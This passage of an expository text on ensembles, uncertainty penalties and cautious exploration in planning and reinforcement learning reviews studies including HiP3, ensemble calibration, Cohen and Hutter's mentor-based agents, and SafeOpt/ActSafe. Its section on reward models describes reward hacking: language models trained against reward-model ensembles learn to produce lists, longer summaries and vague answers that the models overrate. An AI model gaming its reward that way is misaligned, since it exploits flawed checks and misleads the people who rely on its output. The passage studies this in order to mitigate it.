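A designer can also postpone the decision. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* describes HiP3, which learns policies with different degrees of caution from fixed data and chooses between them once it can act. Its motivation is the reversal described earlier between original and changed tasks. These are the mean scores over four datasets after 100,000 steps of further learning:

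| Policy | Original task | Changed task |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | 57.2 | 68.2 |
| Pessimistic | 86.2 | 33.8 |

The changed tasks had stronger gravity, more friction, added noise and different rewards. For a designer who considered both kinds of task equally likely, the two policies would be almost equally good, with averages of 62.7 and 60.0. (On one of the four datasets, the optimistic policy's lead on the changed task was only 1.5 points.)

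HiP3 works as follows:

1. It trains an ensemble of dynamics models on the recordings and uses them to estimate each policy's return and uncertainty.
2. It trains policies for five different balances between high return and low uncertainty, then adjusts them slightly to fill the gaps. This gives a pool of up to 100 policies.
3. It tries each policy once on the new task and keeps the best five.
4. At every step, it chooses one of the five according to the robot's current state. The selected policy acts and learns from the result.

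The last step uses an upper confidence bound, so HiP3 favours policies that it has rarely tried in similar states. It is therefore optimistic when it chooses how cautious to be. On the changed tasks, HiP3 used its most frequently chosen policy for only 42% of the steps on average, which suggests that different states suited different policies.

Over twelve datasets, HiP3 averaged 88.6 on the original tasks and 77.3 on the changed ones. The best competing averages in the main comparison were 71.9 and 59.4, both from a method that learns from scratch without the recordings. A version of HiP3 that trained five policies with fixed weights on return and uncertainty scored 62.6 on four of the changed tasks, compared with 82.1 for the full method. Having several degrees of caution available therefore does not fully explain the result, and the way HiP3 built its pool also mattered.

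The comparison gave HiP3 some extra experience. Each trial in step 3 can last 500 environment steps, so testing 100 policies could use up to 50,000 steps beyond the budget of 100,000. This probably explains little of HiP3's lead, because a version that ranked the policies without trials still scored 78.4 on the same four tasks.

A larger limitation is that HiP3 needs to experiment after training, which is not possible when learning from fixed data alone. In the tests of early learning, its performance also fell at first. The median run took 12,000 steps to return to its starting level, and the slowest took 38,000. The HiP3 paper suggests keeping the original policy as a fallback during this period.

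## Whether the models disagree where they are wrong

An uncertainty penalty lowers a plan's score only if the models disagree about the plan. If they all overrate a dangerous plan by the same amount, the penalty is zero whatever its weight, and the average and lowest scores are as wrong as the highest. Averaging and pessimism therefore protect a planner only when at least one model gives the dangerous plan a low score. Researchers can't work out from theory how often that happens, so they have to measure it on trained networks.

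### Five models with one blind spot

Suppose a car learned to drive in a town without trams and now reaches a junction where a tram is approaching from the side. Every large object of that shape in the recordings it learned from was a building or a parked lorry, so all five of the car's models predict that the tram will stay still. Each model estimates the probability that a plan ends safely. The numbers are invented.

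| Plan | Result | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Model 5 | Highest | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross now | crash | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.96 | **0.97** | **0.962** | **0.95** |
| Wait | safe | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.920 | 0.90 |
| Turn into a narrow lane | safe | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.60 | 0.93 | 0.802 | 0.60 |

The planner drives the car in front of the tram under the best-case, average and worst-case rules, and an uncertainty penalty doesn't help. The standard deviation across the models is 0.007 for crossing, 0.014 for waiting and 0.129 for the lane, so the models agree most about crossing, the plan that ends in a crash. Subtracting the standard deviation therefore slightly increases that plan's lead.

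Now suppose that model 5 had learned from a town with trams and gave crossing a score of 0.10. The average score for crossing would fall to 0.79 and the lowest to 0.10, so the planner would wait under either the average or the worst-case rule. It would still cross under the best-case rule. Under the worst-case rule, one such model is enough to make the planner wait, however large the ensemble. Under the average rule, the model's influence shrinks as the ensemble grows, and the planner would cross if this were the only model out of more than 20 to give crossing a low score.

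Adding models helps only if they miss different hazards. Suppose each model misses a given kind of hazard 20% of the time. If the misses are independent, all five models miss it only 0.03% of the time. But suppose half of each model's misses have a common cause, such as a hazard that never appears in the recordings. All five then miss the hazard 10% of the time, and adding more models trained on the same recordings cannot bring that below 10%.

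### Calibration when the inputs change

The best-known evidence in favour of ensembles comes from image classifiers. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) tested whether a classifier's confidence still matches its accuracy when the images no longer resemble the training data. A classifier is well calibrated if, for example, it correctly labels 80% of the images to which it assigns 80% confidence. The usual measure of calibration error groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups.

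The researchers distorted test images from CIFAR-10 and the much larger ImageNet in 16 ways, each at five strengths. They compared ensembles of ten networks with single networks and several other methods, including temperature scaling, which rescales a trained network's confidence to fit a set of familiar images.

All the methods became less accurate and less well calibrated as the distortions grew stronger. Temperature scaling worked well on familiar images and mild distortions, but its calibration error rose sharply with stronger ones. Ensembles had the highest accuracy on distorted images and the lowest calibration error under strong distortion. Ovadia and colleagues tried ensembles of up to 50 networks, but most of the benefit came from the first five.

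Ensembles also did best on a text task. The networks learned to sort messages from ten internet newsgroups and then received messages from ten others. Only the ensemble was consistently less certain about the unfamiliar messages, as a planner would need it to be.

On handwritten digits, however, a different approximation to the posterior did better than ensembles, and most methods were highly confident about images that did not show digits. In predicting clicks on advertisements, randomly switching off parts of a single network gave better probabilities than ensembles did when the researchers replaced more than 60% of the category labels at random.

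These results are averages over distorted inputs that were not chosen for their scores. Because a planner searches for high-scoring plans, it may still find one that all the models overrate.

### What the disagreement measures

An ensemble can be uncertain about an image because its members disagree or because each member is unsure by itself. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, separated these two sources. If a classifier gives class $i$ the probability $p_i$, they define its uncertainty as

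$$U = 1 - \sum_i p_i^2$$

which is zero when one class has all the probability. The uncertainty of the averaged prediction is then exactly

$$U(\text{average}) = \text{variance across members} + \text{average } U \text{ of the members}$$

Suppose one model gives two classes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.1 and 0.9. The average is 0.5 for each class. Its uncertainty is also 0.5, of which 0.32 comes from disagreement between the models and 0.18 from the models' own uncertainty. Two models that both gave each class 0.5 would produce the same average with no disagreement.

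If disagreement helped identify unfamiliar inputs beyond what the members' own uncertainty shows, it should be higher for unfamiliar images than for familiar ones about which the members are equally unsure. Abe and colleagues tested this with ten ensembles trained on CIFAR-10 and three trained on ImageNet, each with five members. The unfamiliar images came from newly collected test sets and from distorted copies.

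The members disagreed more about the unfamiliar images. But among images with the same average uncertainty per member, disagreement was nearly the same for familiar and unfamiliar ones. Any differences were a few percentage points at most or not statistically significant. So if all the members have low uncertainty about an unfamiliar scene, they will usually disagree as little as they would about a familiar scene with the same uncertainty.

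The mathematics suggests why. The Brier score measures a classifier's error as the squared distance between its probabilities and the correct answer. For every image,

$$\text{Brier score of the average} = \text{average Brier score of the members} - \text{variance across members}$$

The variance is thus exactly how much averaging improves on a typical member. It does not measure the error that remains after averaging. If five members all give the wrong class a probability of 1, the variance is zero and the Brier score is 2, the worst possible.

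A larger single network can bring much the same improvement as an ensemble. Abe and colleagues compared an ensemble of four networks with one larger network that had about the same Brier score, 0.084 on familiar images and 0.210 on unfamiliar ones. Both improved on the original small network for largely the same images, and their improvements had a correlation of 0.81 on familiar images and 0.76 on unfamiliar ones. Ensembles also did no better on unfamiliar images than single networks that were equally accurate on familiar ones, even when the ensemble members had different designs.

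A test by Ovadia and colleagues seems to conflict with this. They doubled the filters in their single networks and found no improvement under medium or strong distortion. But their wider networks were no more accurate on those images than the originals, whereas Abe and colleagues chose a larger network that matched the ensemble's performance. Abe and colleagues acknowledge that such a network can be hard to train and still consider ensembles a reliable way to improve accuracy, but their results count against treating disagreement as a separate warning of error.

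### Disagreement and errors in predicted motion

Dynamics models predict numbers, such as positions and speeds, rather than classes, so the results for classifiers may not carry over to them. Methods that penalise disagreement between dynamics models assume that the models disagree strongly where their predictions are wrong. Lin and colleagues say that prediction error in unfamiliar regions is typically highly correlated with epistemic uncertainty, and that this correlation motivates such penalties.

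*Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) tested whether models disagree where they are wrong by comparing several uncertainty penalties with the models' true prediction errors. For models of a simulated hopping robot learned from a mixture of expert and mediocre recordings, the plain variance across the ensemble followed the true error most closely. With careful tuning, simple penalties like this also matched the best methods of the time on standard robot tasks.

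The uncertainty measures were more closely related to prediction error than to a state's distance from the training data. This helps a planner, because it does not need to avoid an unfamiliar state if the models predict it correctly.

Disagreement can correlate strongly with error and still miss the error that determines which plan is chosen. Suppose that 1,000 plans are equally good. The models overrate 999 of them by amounts spread evenly between 0 and 1, and their disagreement about each of these plans equals the error exactly. They overrate the last plan by 3 and agree about it completely. Over all 1,000 plans, the correlation between disagreement and error is 0.95. Subtracting the disagreement corrects the first 999 scores exactly but leaves the last one 3 too high, so the planner always picks the last plan.

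### When exact averaging does worse

An ensemble only roughly approximates the posterior, but a closer approximation does not always give better predictions. Abe and colleagues did find that exact Bayesian inference produces more disagreement on unfamiliar inputs, even after they allowed for noise in the data. However, *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (2021) shows that a close approximation to the full Bayesian average can classify shifted inputs less accurately than a single network trained in the ordinary way.

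This is because the training data do not constrain some of the network's weights. Suppose one pixel is black, with the value 0, in every training image. The network multiplies this value by a weight $w$, so the pixel contributes $w \times 0 = 0$ whatever the weight is. The training data therefore contain no information about $w$, and its posterior is the same as its prior, typically a normal distribution around zero.

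Ordinary training with regularisation moves the weight on an unused pixel towards zero, the most probable value under the prior. If noise later gives that pixel a value of $z$, it has little effect on the single network. The Bayesian average includes many networks with large positive or negative weights on the pixel, and each adds a different amount $wz$ to its calculation.

These amounts do not cancel out, because a rectified linear unit turns negative inputs into zero. A unit whose input is −1 should output 0, but if the noisy pixel adds a random amount with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 3, the unit's average output is 0.76. Many such units together can change the predicted class. The same problem arises when several pixels always vary together in the training data, because some combinations of their weights then have no effect on the fit.

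In this case, the models disagree about an image that the single network would classify correctly, so a planner with an uncertainty penalty could reject a good plan because of a few noisy pixels. A prior that made large weights on unused inputs unlikely would reduce the problem.

Ignoring the pixel isn't always right, though. If it belonged to a warning lamp that never came on during training, five regularised networks would all learn to ignore it and would all predict no fault when the lamp lit up. The Bayesian average would at least be uncertain. Which error is worse depends on whether inputs that never varied in training usually matter, and the training data can't show whether they do.

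### Reward models under heavy search

Researchers have measured shared errors most thoroughly in reward models for language models, where a separate judge can check whether the answer an ensemble scores highest is good.

Coste and colleagues used a reward model with 7 billion parameters to judge pairs of answers. They trained five smaller models, each with 44 million parameters in the main experiments, to predict the judge's preferences. In one version, they reversed 25% of those preferences at random, because human judges often disagree at about that rate. They looked for overoptimisation, which occurs when the small models' scores keep rising as the search continues but the judge's score starts to fall.

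When the system picked the best of up to 12,500 answers, the worst-case rule and the variance penalty prevented overoptimisation with both clean and noisy preferences, while the average rule prevented it only with clean ones. Compared with a single reward model, ensembles raised the judge's final score by up to about 30% with clean preferences and 75% with noisy ones.

The researchers also trained the language model by reinforcement learning to produce answers with high scores. The cautious rules reduced overoptimisation here but did not eliminate it. Adding a small penalty for moving away from the original language model eliminated it without noticeably reducing performance. With a single reward model, the penalty had to be 20 times larger to do this, and performance suffered.

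Part of the reason is that the language model found answers that some of the reward models overrated when training used their average score. With noisy preferences, disagreement between the reward models grew to about 2.5 times its initial level under the average score, but to only about 1.2 times under the variance penalty.

Coste and colleagues point out that the worst-case rule works as long as at least one member does not overestimate the true reward. Their experiment made this condition more likely to hold, because errors from randomly reversed preferences don't consistently favour any particular kind of answer. The experiment also could not detect a flaw that the judge rewarded.

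Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human preferences for two of their three tasks and got less encouraging results. They pretrained five language models with different random seeds, then fine-tuned each one five times as a reward model, again with different seeds. This gave 25 reward models for each task and model size, from which they built ensembles of five. The members of an ensemble either came from different pretrained models or shared one and differed only in fine-tuning.

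All 25 models were about equally accurate on familiar data. The largest, with 3 billion parameters, predicted preferences between summaries of Reddit posts with an average accuracy of 71.4% and a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Yet two models with different pretraining picked different winners from 16 candidate summaries more than half the time. When one model picked a winner, others with the same pretraining also tended to overrate it, while those with different pretraining scored it clearly lower.

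Different pretraining also made the ensembles more useful. For the next table, the system used the largest reward models to pick the best of up to 64 summaries, and a still larger reward model compared that summary with one from the original language model.

| Reward model | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|
| One model | 85.3% |
| Five models, different fine-tuning, average rule | 87.3% |
| Five models, different pretraining, average rule | 90.0% |

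The choice of rule for combining scores mattered less than the choice of models. Eisenstein and colleagues tried the mean, the median, the minimum and the mean minus one standard deviation, and the mean was usually the best or close to it. The minimum was worse overall, though it did slightly better than the mean at summarising with smaller reward models. To take a minimum, they had to put the models' scores on a common scale, so they trained each model to keep the sum of the two scores in every pair close to zero.

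Coste and colleagues may have found a greater need for caution because they searched over more answers. The highest-scoring of 12,500 answers is far more likely than the highest-scoring of 64 to be one that a single member badly overrates. Taking the lowest score any member gives guards against such errors, but in a search over fewer answers it may discard more useful information than it preserves.

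Reinforcement learning exposed errors that all the members shared. The reward models for a helpful assistant gave higher scores to lists. About 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the preference data were lists, but after training on the ensemble's average score, roughly 50% of the assistant's answers were lists. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length, and the longest passage they copied from the post also doubled. On a third task, which rewarded factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, since a vague summary contains fewer claims that could be false.

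The same trends appeared when the researchers trained with individual members. Taking the minimum score across the ensemble could not have prevented them, because every member gave these answers a high score. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well for close decisions but can underestimate it far from the data, where all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

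The choice of judge also affected the results. A language model not trained on the preference data found more cases than the larger reward model did in which further training made the answers worse. A judge trained on the same data as the ensemble can make the same errors and so miss them.

Pretraining five models takes a lot of compute, so later work has looked for ensembles that need less. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) gave one network three output layers and found that it did about as well as three full reward models. The network and the full models all started from the same pretrained model, so the full ensemble may have been little more diverse than the single network. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which ensembles did better when each member had its own small set of adjustments throughout the network than when it had only its own output layer.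 Neither result shows how to remove a bias that comes from the shared preference data.

### Pessimism without an ensemble

A planner can also be cautious without relying on disagreement. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, use a single reward model and penalise answers that the original language model would rarely give. Their method works as follows:

1. It draws $N$ answers from the language model and scores each one. The score of answer $y$ is $\hat r(y)$.
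2. It gives each answer a weight of $\max\{0, (\hat r(y)-\lambda)/\beta\}$. The designer sets $\beta$, and the method adjusts $\lambda$ until the average weight is 1.
3. It goes through the answers in random order, accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight, and returns the first one it accepts.

With a large $N$, this procedure draws an answer from the distribution $p$ that maximises

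$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}[\hat r(y)] - \frac{\beta}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\left(\frac{p(y)}{\pi(y)}-1\right)^2\right]$$

where $\pi$ is the language model's own distribution over answers. The penalty is large if the system gives some answer much more often than the language model would.

Suppose a reward model gives a score of 0.8 to the 30% of a language model's answers that are correct, and 0.2 to the 69.9% that are plainly wrong. The remaining 0.1% are also wrong, but have a flaw that leads the reward model to score them 1. Picking the highest-scoring of ten answers gives a correct one 96% of the time. With 100 answers this falls to 90%, with 1,000 to 37%, and with 8,192 to 0.03%, because the candidates then almost always include a wrong answer that scores 1.

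With $\beta = 0.1$, the pessimistic method gives flawed answers a weight of 5.3 and correct ones 3.3. It therefore returns a correct answer 99.5% of the time, and a larger $N$ does not change this. But with $\beta = 0.5$, the method would be too cautious and return a correct answer only 55% of the time. Five reward models with the same flaw would not have protected against it under any of the three rules.

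Huang and colleagues prove a general version of this contrast. Let $\varepsilon^2$ be the reward model's average squared error on the language model's answers. On some problems, picking the best of $N$ answers loses at least about $\varepsilon\sqrt N$, which grows as more answers are sampled. With the right $\beta$ and enough samples, the pessimistic method's loss is at most proportional to $\varepsilon\sqrt C$, where $C$ measures how much more often an ideal system would give its answers than the language model does. If the ideal system gave only the correct answers in the example, $C$ would be 1/0.3, or about 3.3. No method can improve on this bound by more than a constant factor on every problem.

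They also tested the method on school mathematics problems, using four reward models of increasing size. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy compared with the language model's ordinary answers.

| Reward model, parameters | Pessimistic method | Best of 8,192 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion | +0.87 ± 0.94 | −5.61 ± 1.13 |
| 2 billion | +5.61 ± 0.92 | +4.10 ± 1.08 |
| 3 billion | +12.03 ± 0.90 | +12.12 ± 0.95 |
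| 7 billion | +12.44 ± 0.88 | +13.12 ± 0.96 |

Pessimism prevented a clear loss with the weakest reward model and brought no gain with the two largest. On two other sets of problems, it usually had the higher average, but many of the differences were not statistically significant. The comparison also gave pessimism an advantage, because the researchers used the best value of $\beta$ but did not look for the best number of answers for the simple method.

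This form of caution, like the proximal penalty on departures from recorded behaviour, depends on bad options being rare in the original behaviour. If 8% of the language model's answers in the example were flawed, instead of 0.1%, and 62% were plainly wrong, the pessimistic method with $\beta = 0.1$ would return a flawed answer about a third of the time.

### How to test a particular system

These studies disagree about how useful ensembles are partly because they tested different models, data and searches. For a particular planner, the quantity to measure is how often every model overrates the plan that the planner chooses. If $\hat y$ is that plan and $V(\hat y)$ its true value, this is the share of tests in which

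$$\min_k J_k(\hat y) > V(\hat y) + t$$

where $t$ is an error small enough to tolerate. The designer can estimate it in a simulator by leaving one kind of hazard out of the training data, such as trams or roundabouts, and then running the full planner on scenes that contain it. Random plans would give too favourable an answer, because the search looks for plans that the models overrate.

If the rate of shared errors is high, changing the rule for combining scores will not help much. The designer needs either a safeguard that does not depend on the models or models that make different errors, which may require different pretraining, different sensors or recordings from other towns. If the rate is low but the planner still crashes, the designer can check the models' scores for the crashes to see whether a more cautious rule would have chosen a safer plan. The comparison should include a single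 larger network that takes as much computation to run, since its accuracy may bring the same benefit. The true value of each plan must come from the simulated outcome or from a judge that did not learn from the same data.

The number of different hazards tested matters more than the number of runs. If at least one model predicts the danger in every test of 300 independently chosen kinds of hazard, the designer can be 95% confident that the rate at which all the models miss such hazards together is below about 1%. With only ten kinds, the upper limit is 26%, even if the car meets each kind a thousand times. Neither figure covers kinds of hazard that nobody thought to include in the tests.

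## Whether mistakes can be undone, and when to stop or ask

If every model in the ensemble misses a hazard, the planner can discover it only by running into it. Optimistic planning depends on the planner surviving to use what it learned, and the risk that it won't is a reason for pessimism.

### A slot machine that can end the game

In the slot machine with an untried arm, an agent that tried arm 1 ten times and then committed earned about 60.2 over 100 pulls, against 50 for staying with arm 0. Now add a probability $p$ that the first pull of arm 1 ends the game at a cost of 1,000. Exploring pays only if

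$$(1-p)\cdot 60.2 \;-\; 1000\,p \;>\; 50$$

which requires $p < 10.2/1060.2$, or just under 1%. Better exploration hardly changes this limit. Even an agent that learned arm 1's exact payout rate from one pull would average at most 62.5 if it survived, which raises the limit only to 1.2%.

A longer game justifies more risk because an agent that survives has more time to use the better arm. With ten trials, the limit is 7% for 1,000 pulls and 16% for 10,000. It never exceeds 20%, however long the game, because the agent risks all its future rewards for an average improvement of at most a quarter.

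Suppose the agent assigns a 2% probability to models in which the first pull is fatal. Under the best-case rule, it still explores, because other models predict a high payout. Under the average rule, it does not explore, but it would if the probability were 0.5%. Under the worst-case rule, it would not explore even if the probability were one in a million.

An ensemble can miss this danger, because five independent draws from that posterior would include no fatal model 90% of the time. The average rule would then explore, and the worst-case rule could not account for the danger either. If one of the five models did predict death, it would have a weight of 20% instead of 2%.

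### Why thorough exploration ends in destruction

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove a more general result about exploration. They study asymptotically optimal agents, which in the long run do as well as possible from wherever they are, in any environment whose probabilities a program could compute. Such environments can change over time and contain traps. An agent stuck in a trap still counts as optimal if it can do no better from there.

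By the theorem, with probability 1, every event either happens to such an agent or becomes inaccessible to it. If the event is the agent's destruction, either something destroys the agent, or after some point it never has a recognisable opportunity to destroy itself with more than negligible probability. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation. For example, an autopilot that can no longer crash the aircraft has lost most of its control over it.

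The proof has three steps:

1. Take any plan that the agent has tried 1,000 times. Some possible environment matches everything the agent has seen so far, but pays the maximum reward forever after the 1,001st try.
2. If the agent never tried the plan again, it would fall short of the optimum in that environment. An agent that is optimal in every computable environment therefore has to try again, and the same argument applies after every further try. It repeats the plan without end, as long as the situation in which the plan starts keeps recurring.
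3. If the plan destroys the agent with probability at least $\varepsilon$ each time, the agent survives $n$ tries with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, which falls towards zero. With a risk of 1% per try, it survives 100 tries 37% of the time and 500 tries 0.7% of the time.

The theorem assumes that the true environment has no "heaven", a course of action that leads to nearly maximal rewards forever. An agent that had found one could safely stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues add that even without this assumption, the conclusion holds for all existing asymptotically optimal agents. One of these agents repeatedly samples a single model from the posterior and acts on it for increasingly long periods, so sampling a model at random does not avoid the problem.

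The result applies over unlimited time to agents that rule out no computable environment. It does not establish how soon destruction happens, and it does not cover a planner that stops exploring after a fixed number of trials.

An agent that averages over its models can avoid this, because it may decide that exploring is no longer worthwhile. In an example from the same paper, action 0 always gives a reward of 0.5, while action 1 gives no reward until some unknown time and a reward of 1 from then on. The agent assigns probability 0.5 to that time never coming, and each step's reward counts 0.9 times as much as the previous step's. On a scale where receiving a reward of 1 at every step is worth 1, trying action 1 at the start is worth 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it.

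If the agent tries action 1 at step 100 and gets no reward, the probability that action 1 will never give one rises to 102/103. Another try is then worth at most about 0.455, so the agent should stay with action 0. It would miss the higher reward if action 1 started giving it at step 200. Cohen and colleagues consider it reasonable for an agent to stop exploring when exploration is dangerous.

### Letting a mentor explore

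Cohen and colleagues also describe Mentee, an agent that leaves exploration to a mentor, such as a human pilot or an existing trusted system. When Mentee acts for itself, it maximises expected reward over its posterior. At each step the mentor may act instead, with a probability that increases with how much Mentee expects to learn from watching.

Mentee is proven to eventually earn at least as much as the mentor, with a probability of asking that falls to zero. The proof relies on a contradiction: Mentee starts with a finite amount to learn, but it would gain an infinite amount of information if the probability of asking stayed above some fixed level.

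In simulations, Mentee moved through a grid of 100 cells, each with a 20% chance of containing a trap that imposed a penalty of 30 at every later step. The mentor knew where the traps were and otherwise moved at random. Over 20 simulations, Mentee earned more reward than each of three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. It also earned more than its mentor, while asking for help on only about 7% of steps. A real mentor might not have the knowledge a task requires, as this one did.

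Mentee's exploration is only as safe as its mentor, and its other actions have no safety guarantee. It could still enter a trap if its posterior average wrongly predicted a reward there.

### A pessimist that respects precedent

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, deal with this gap by making the agent pessimistic when it acts for itself. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and at each step the agent does the following:

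1. It ranks its models by posterior probability and keeps the most probable ones until together they cover more than a fraction $\beta$ of the total.
2. It finds the policy whose lowest expected reward under any of these models is greatest. This lowest reward is the policy's pessimistic value.
3. It draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor from its posterior, and calculates what the mentor would earn.
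4. It asks the mentor to act if that amount exceeds the pessimistic value by more than a random margin, or if the pessimistic value is zero. Otherwise it follows its own policy.

The main safety result is about events that have never happened. Let $E$ be such an event, $w(\mu)$ the prior probability of the true model, and $c_E$ the prior probability of a "disaster" model divided by that of the true one. The disaster model matches the truth until $E$ happens and predicts zero reward forever afterwards. With probability at least

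$$1 - \frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)}$$

the agent never causes $E$ for the first time. Either the mentor causes it, or it never happens.

Until $E$ happens, the two models make identical predictions, so no data can favour either one. If $\beta$ is high enough, the disaster model stays among the agent's leading models. Any policy that would immediately cause $E$ then has a pessimistic value of zero, so the agent either prefers another policy or asks the mentor.

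The proof depends on models that predict disaster without evidence, the same models that made a strict worst-case rule look absurd earlier. A model that predicts disaster after the first try stops the agent from exploring, just as a model that predicted heaven after one more try forced it to explore in the theorem about curiosity. The designers don't need to define a catastrophe or even recognise one, as long as it belongs to the class of events that the agent's models can represent.

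The required $\beta$ can be very close to 100%. If the true model has a prior probability of one in a thousand and the disaster model is a tenth as probable, a 95% guarantee requires a $\beta$ of at least 99.9995%. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone at first, so that the agent starts with much more confidence in the true model. If that raised the true model's probability to one half, a $\beta$ of 99.75% would be enough.

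The agent also eventually earns at least as much reward as its mentor, and the probability that it asks the mentor falls to zero. It can even do better than its mentor. In one example, the mentor chooses between heads and tails by tossing a fair coin, although heads gives a reward of 1 and tails only 0.5. The agent learns to choose heads more than half the time, however pessimistic it is.

These guarantees have several limitations. Nobody can run the agent with a rich set of models, because the calculations are intractable. The performance results hold only in the limit, with no bound on how often the agent asks in its first year. The true model must be among those the agent considers. The theorem applies to good events as well as bad ones, so the agent would be equally reluctant to cause a beneficial event for the first time. Finally, the mentor must be able to act whenever the agent asks,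 and the agent's caution is no use if the mentor causes a catastrophe while exploring.

### Optimistic about reward, pessimistic about safety

A planner does not have to treat all uncertainty alike. It can be optimistic about how much it will earn and pessimistic about whether it will survive. If $R_k(y)$ is the reward that model $k$ predicts for plan $y$, $C_k(y)$ the predicted risk of permanent harm, and $d$ the highest acceptable risk, one such rule is

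$$\max_y \max_k R_k(y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \max_k C_k(y) \le d$$

For example, suppose the delivery robot has two models and accepts a daily risk of permanent damage of at most 0.1%.

| Route | Deliveries, model 1 | Deliveries, model 2 | Risk, model 1 | Risk, model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main road | 5 | 5 | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| Canal path | 12 | 0 | 0% | 20% |
| Side street | 8 | 1 | 0% | 0.05% |

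If the robot considers only deliveries, it takes the canal path under the best-case and average rules, and the main road under the worst-case rule. Under the mixed rule, it excludes the canal path because of model 2's prediction, then tries the side street. If the side street turns out badly, the robot loses a day's deliveries but can almost certainly work the next day.

SafeOpt, a method from 2015, applies this idea to choosing settings, such as those of a robot's controller. It starts from a setting that its users know to be safe and tries another only if a pessimistic estimate of that setting's performance is above a safety limit. Each trial improves the estimates for similar settings, so more of them can qualify as safe. The method may never find an excellent setting if reaching it requires trying others that the method can't show to be safe.

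In *ActSafe*, As, Sukhija and colleagues (2024) extend the approach to sequences of actions. Their planner learns a model of the system, plans optimistically about the model's epistemic uncertainty, and applies the safety constraints pessimistically. They prove that, under regularity assumptions about the system and its constraints, the planner stays safe while it learns and finds a nearly optimal policy in finite time. They also built a practical version that can learn from images, and report that it stayed safe during learning and matched or beat the best existing methods on difficult exploration tasks in standard simulated benchmarks.

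ActSafe is safe only if its model's error ranges are reliable. The designer also has to specify what counts as harm, which Cohen and Hutter's agent does not require.

### When every plan is bad

A rule for combining scores only compares plans. Suppose a car comes over a hill and a lorry is blocking the road. Each model estimates the probability that a plan ends safely.

| Plan | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Highest | Average | Lowest |
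|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steer around | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.06 | **0.20** | **0.10** | 0.04 |
| Brake hard | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.09 | **0.08** |
| Carry on | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.033 | 0.02 |

A planner using the best-case or average rule steers around the lorry, and one using the worst-case rule brakes. Under every model, both plans have at least an 80% chance of ending in a crash. A planner needs a separate test of whether its best plan is good enough, and a fallback for when it isn't.

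The planner can't use disagreement alone as that test, because these models make nearly the same prediction, that braking will fail. The planner also needs a minimum acceptable score, which is easier to set for a probability of safety than for a measure of how closely a plan resembles expert driving.

### Asking an expert

Adaptive robust imitative planning, a version of the driving planner by Filos and colleagues, requests a plan from an expert when the variance of its chosen plan's scores across the models exceeds a set threshold. It then follows the expert's plan and updates its models with the new example.

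To test whether variance across the ensemble gives a useful warning, they collected 50 scenes for each method in which it crashed and recorded its uncertainty 4 seconds before impact. They conclude that the variance was useful for detecting danger, but a low likelihood from a single model was not a reliable warning.

Fifty crashes are too few to show that a detector is reliable. If it caught 45 of them, its true detection rate could plausibly be from 78% to 97%. Even if it caught all 50, it might miss up to about 6% of crashes.

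Four seconds may be enough time for an alert driver. At 50 km/h a car travels 56 metres in that time, and a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes firmly can stop in about 35 metres. Four seconds may not be enough for a passenger who was reading and would first have to work out what was wrong. In the experiments, the expert was the simulator's autopilot, which has no such delay.

On the tasks where the original planner did worst, the success rate rose as the expert provided more demonstrations. Filos and colleagues warn that the planner can forget earlier skills when it learns new ones and may need many examples. They leave both problems to later work.

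A human supervisor could instead watch and intervene without being asked. Cohen and Hutter point out that a supervisor may not recognise a dangerous sequence of actions in time, even if they would never carry it out themselves. An agent that asks before it acts relies on its own uncertainty estimate rather than on the supervisor spotting the danger.

### Returning to familiar states

A planner without an expert can try to return to situations it knows. *Get Back Here* (Cideron, Tabanpour and colleagues, 2023) presents POIR, a method that does this for robot arms. POIR trains two ensembles of 27 networks on recordings of a human operator. One imitates the operator's actions, and the other predicts the next state.

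At each step, POIR simulates 4,000 short action sequences, made by adding random variation to the imitated actions. It scores each sequence by how close it stays to states in the recordings, then carries out the first action of the best one. It can measure closeness directly by the distance to the nearest recorded state, or indirectly by how much the networks agree.

Cideron and colleagues tested POIR on a task of placing a can in a bin. It did about as well as an ensemble of imitators when the starting positions matched those in the recordings. When the starting positions varied five times as much, POIR's success rate was 20% to 30% higher than the ensemble's.

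The results come from a simulated arm that can usually move back to where it was, whereas a car that has already entered a roundabout can't return to the familiar road behind it. To find a way back, the planner also has to use its models outside the familiar region, where they are least accurate.

### Switching to a cautious controller

Another remedy is a second controller that does not depend on the learned models. *Safe, Out-of-Distribution-Adaptive MPC with Conformalized Neural Network Ensembles* (Contreras, Shorinwa and Schwager, 2025) uses one in a car that drives among pedestrians. An ensemble predicts where a pedestrian will walk, and in familiar conditions the car avoids the average predicted path. When the predictions differ too much, the car switches to a fallback controller that avoids every place the pedestrian could reach at an assumed maximum speed.

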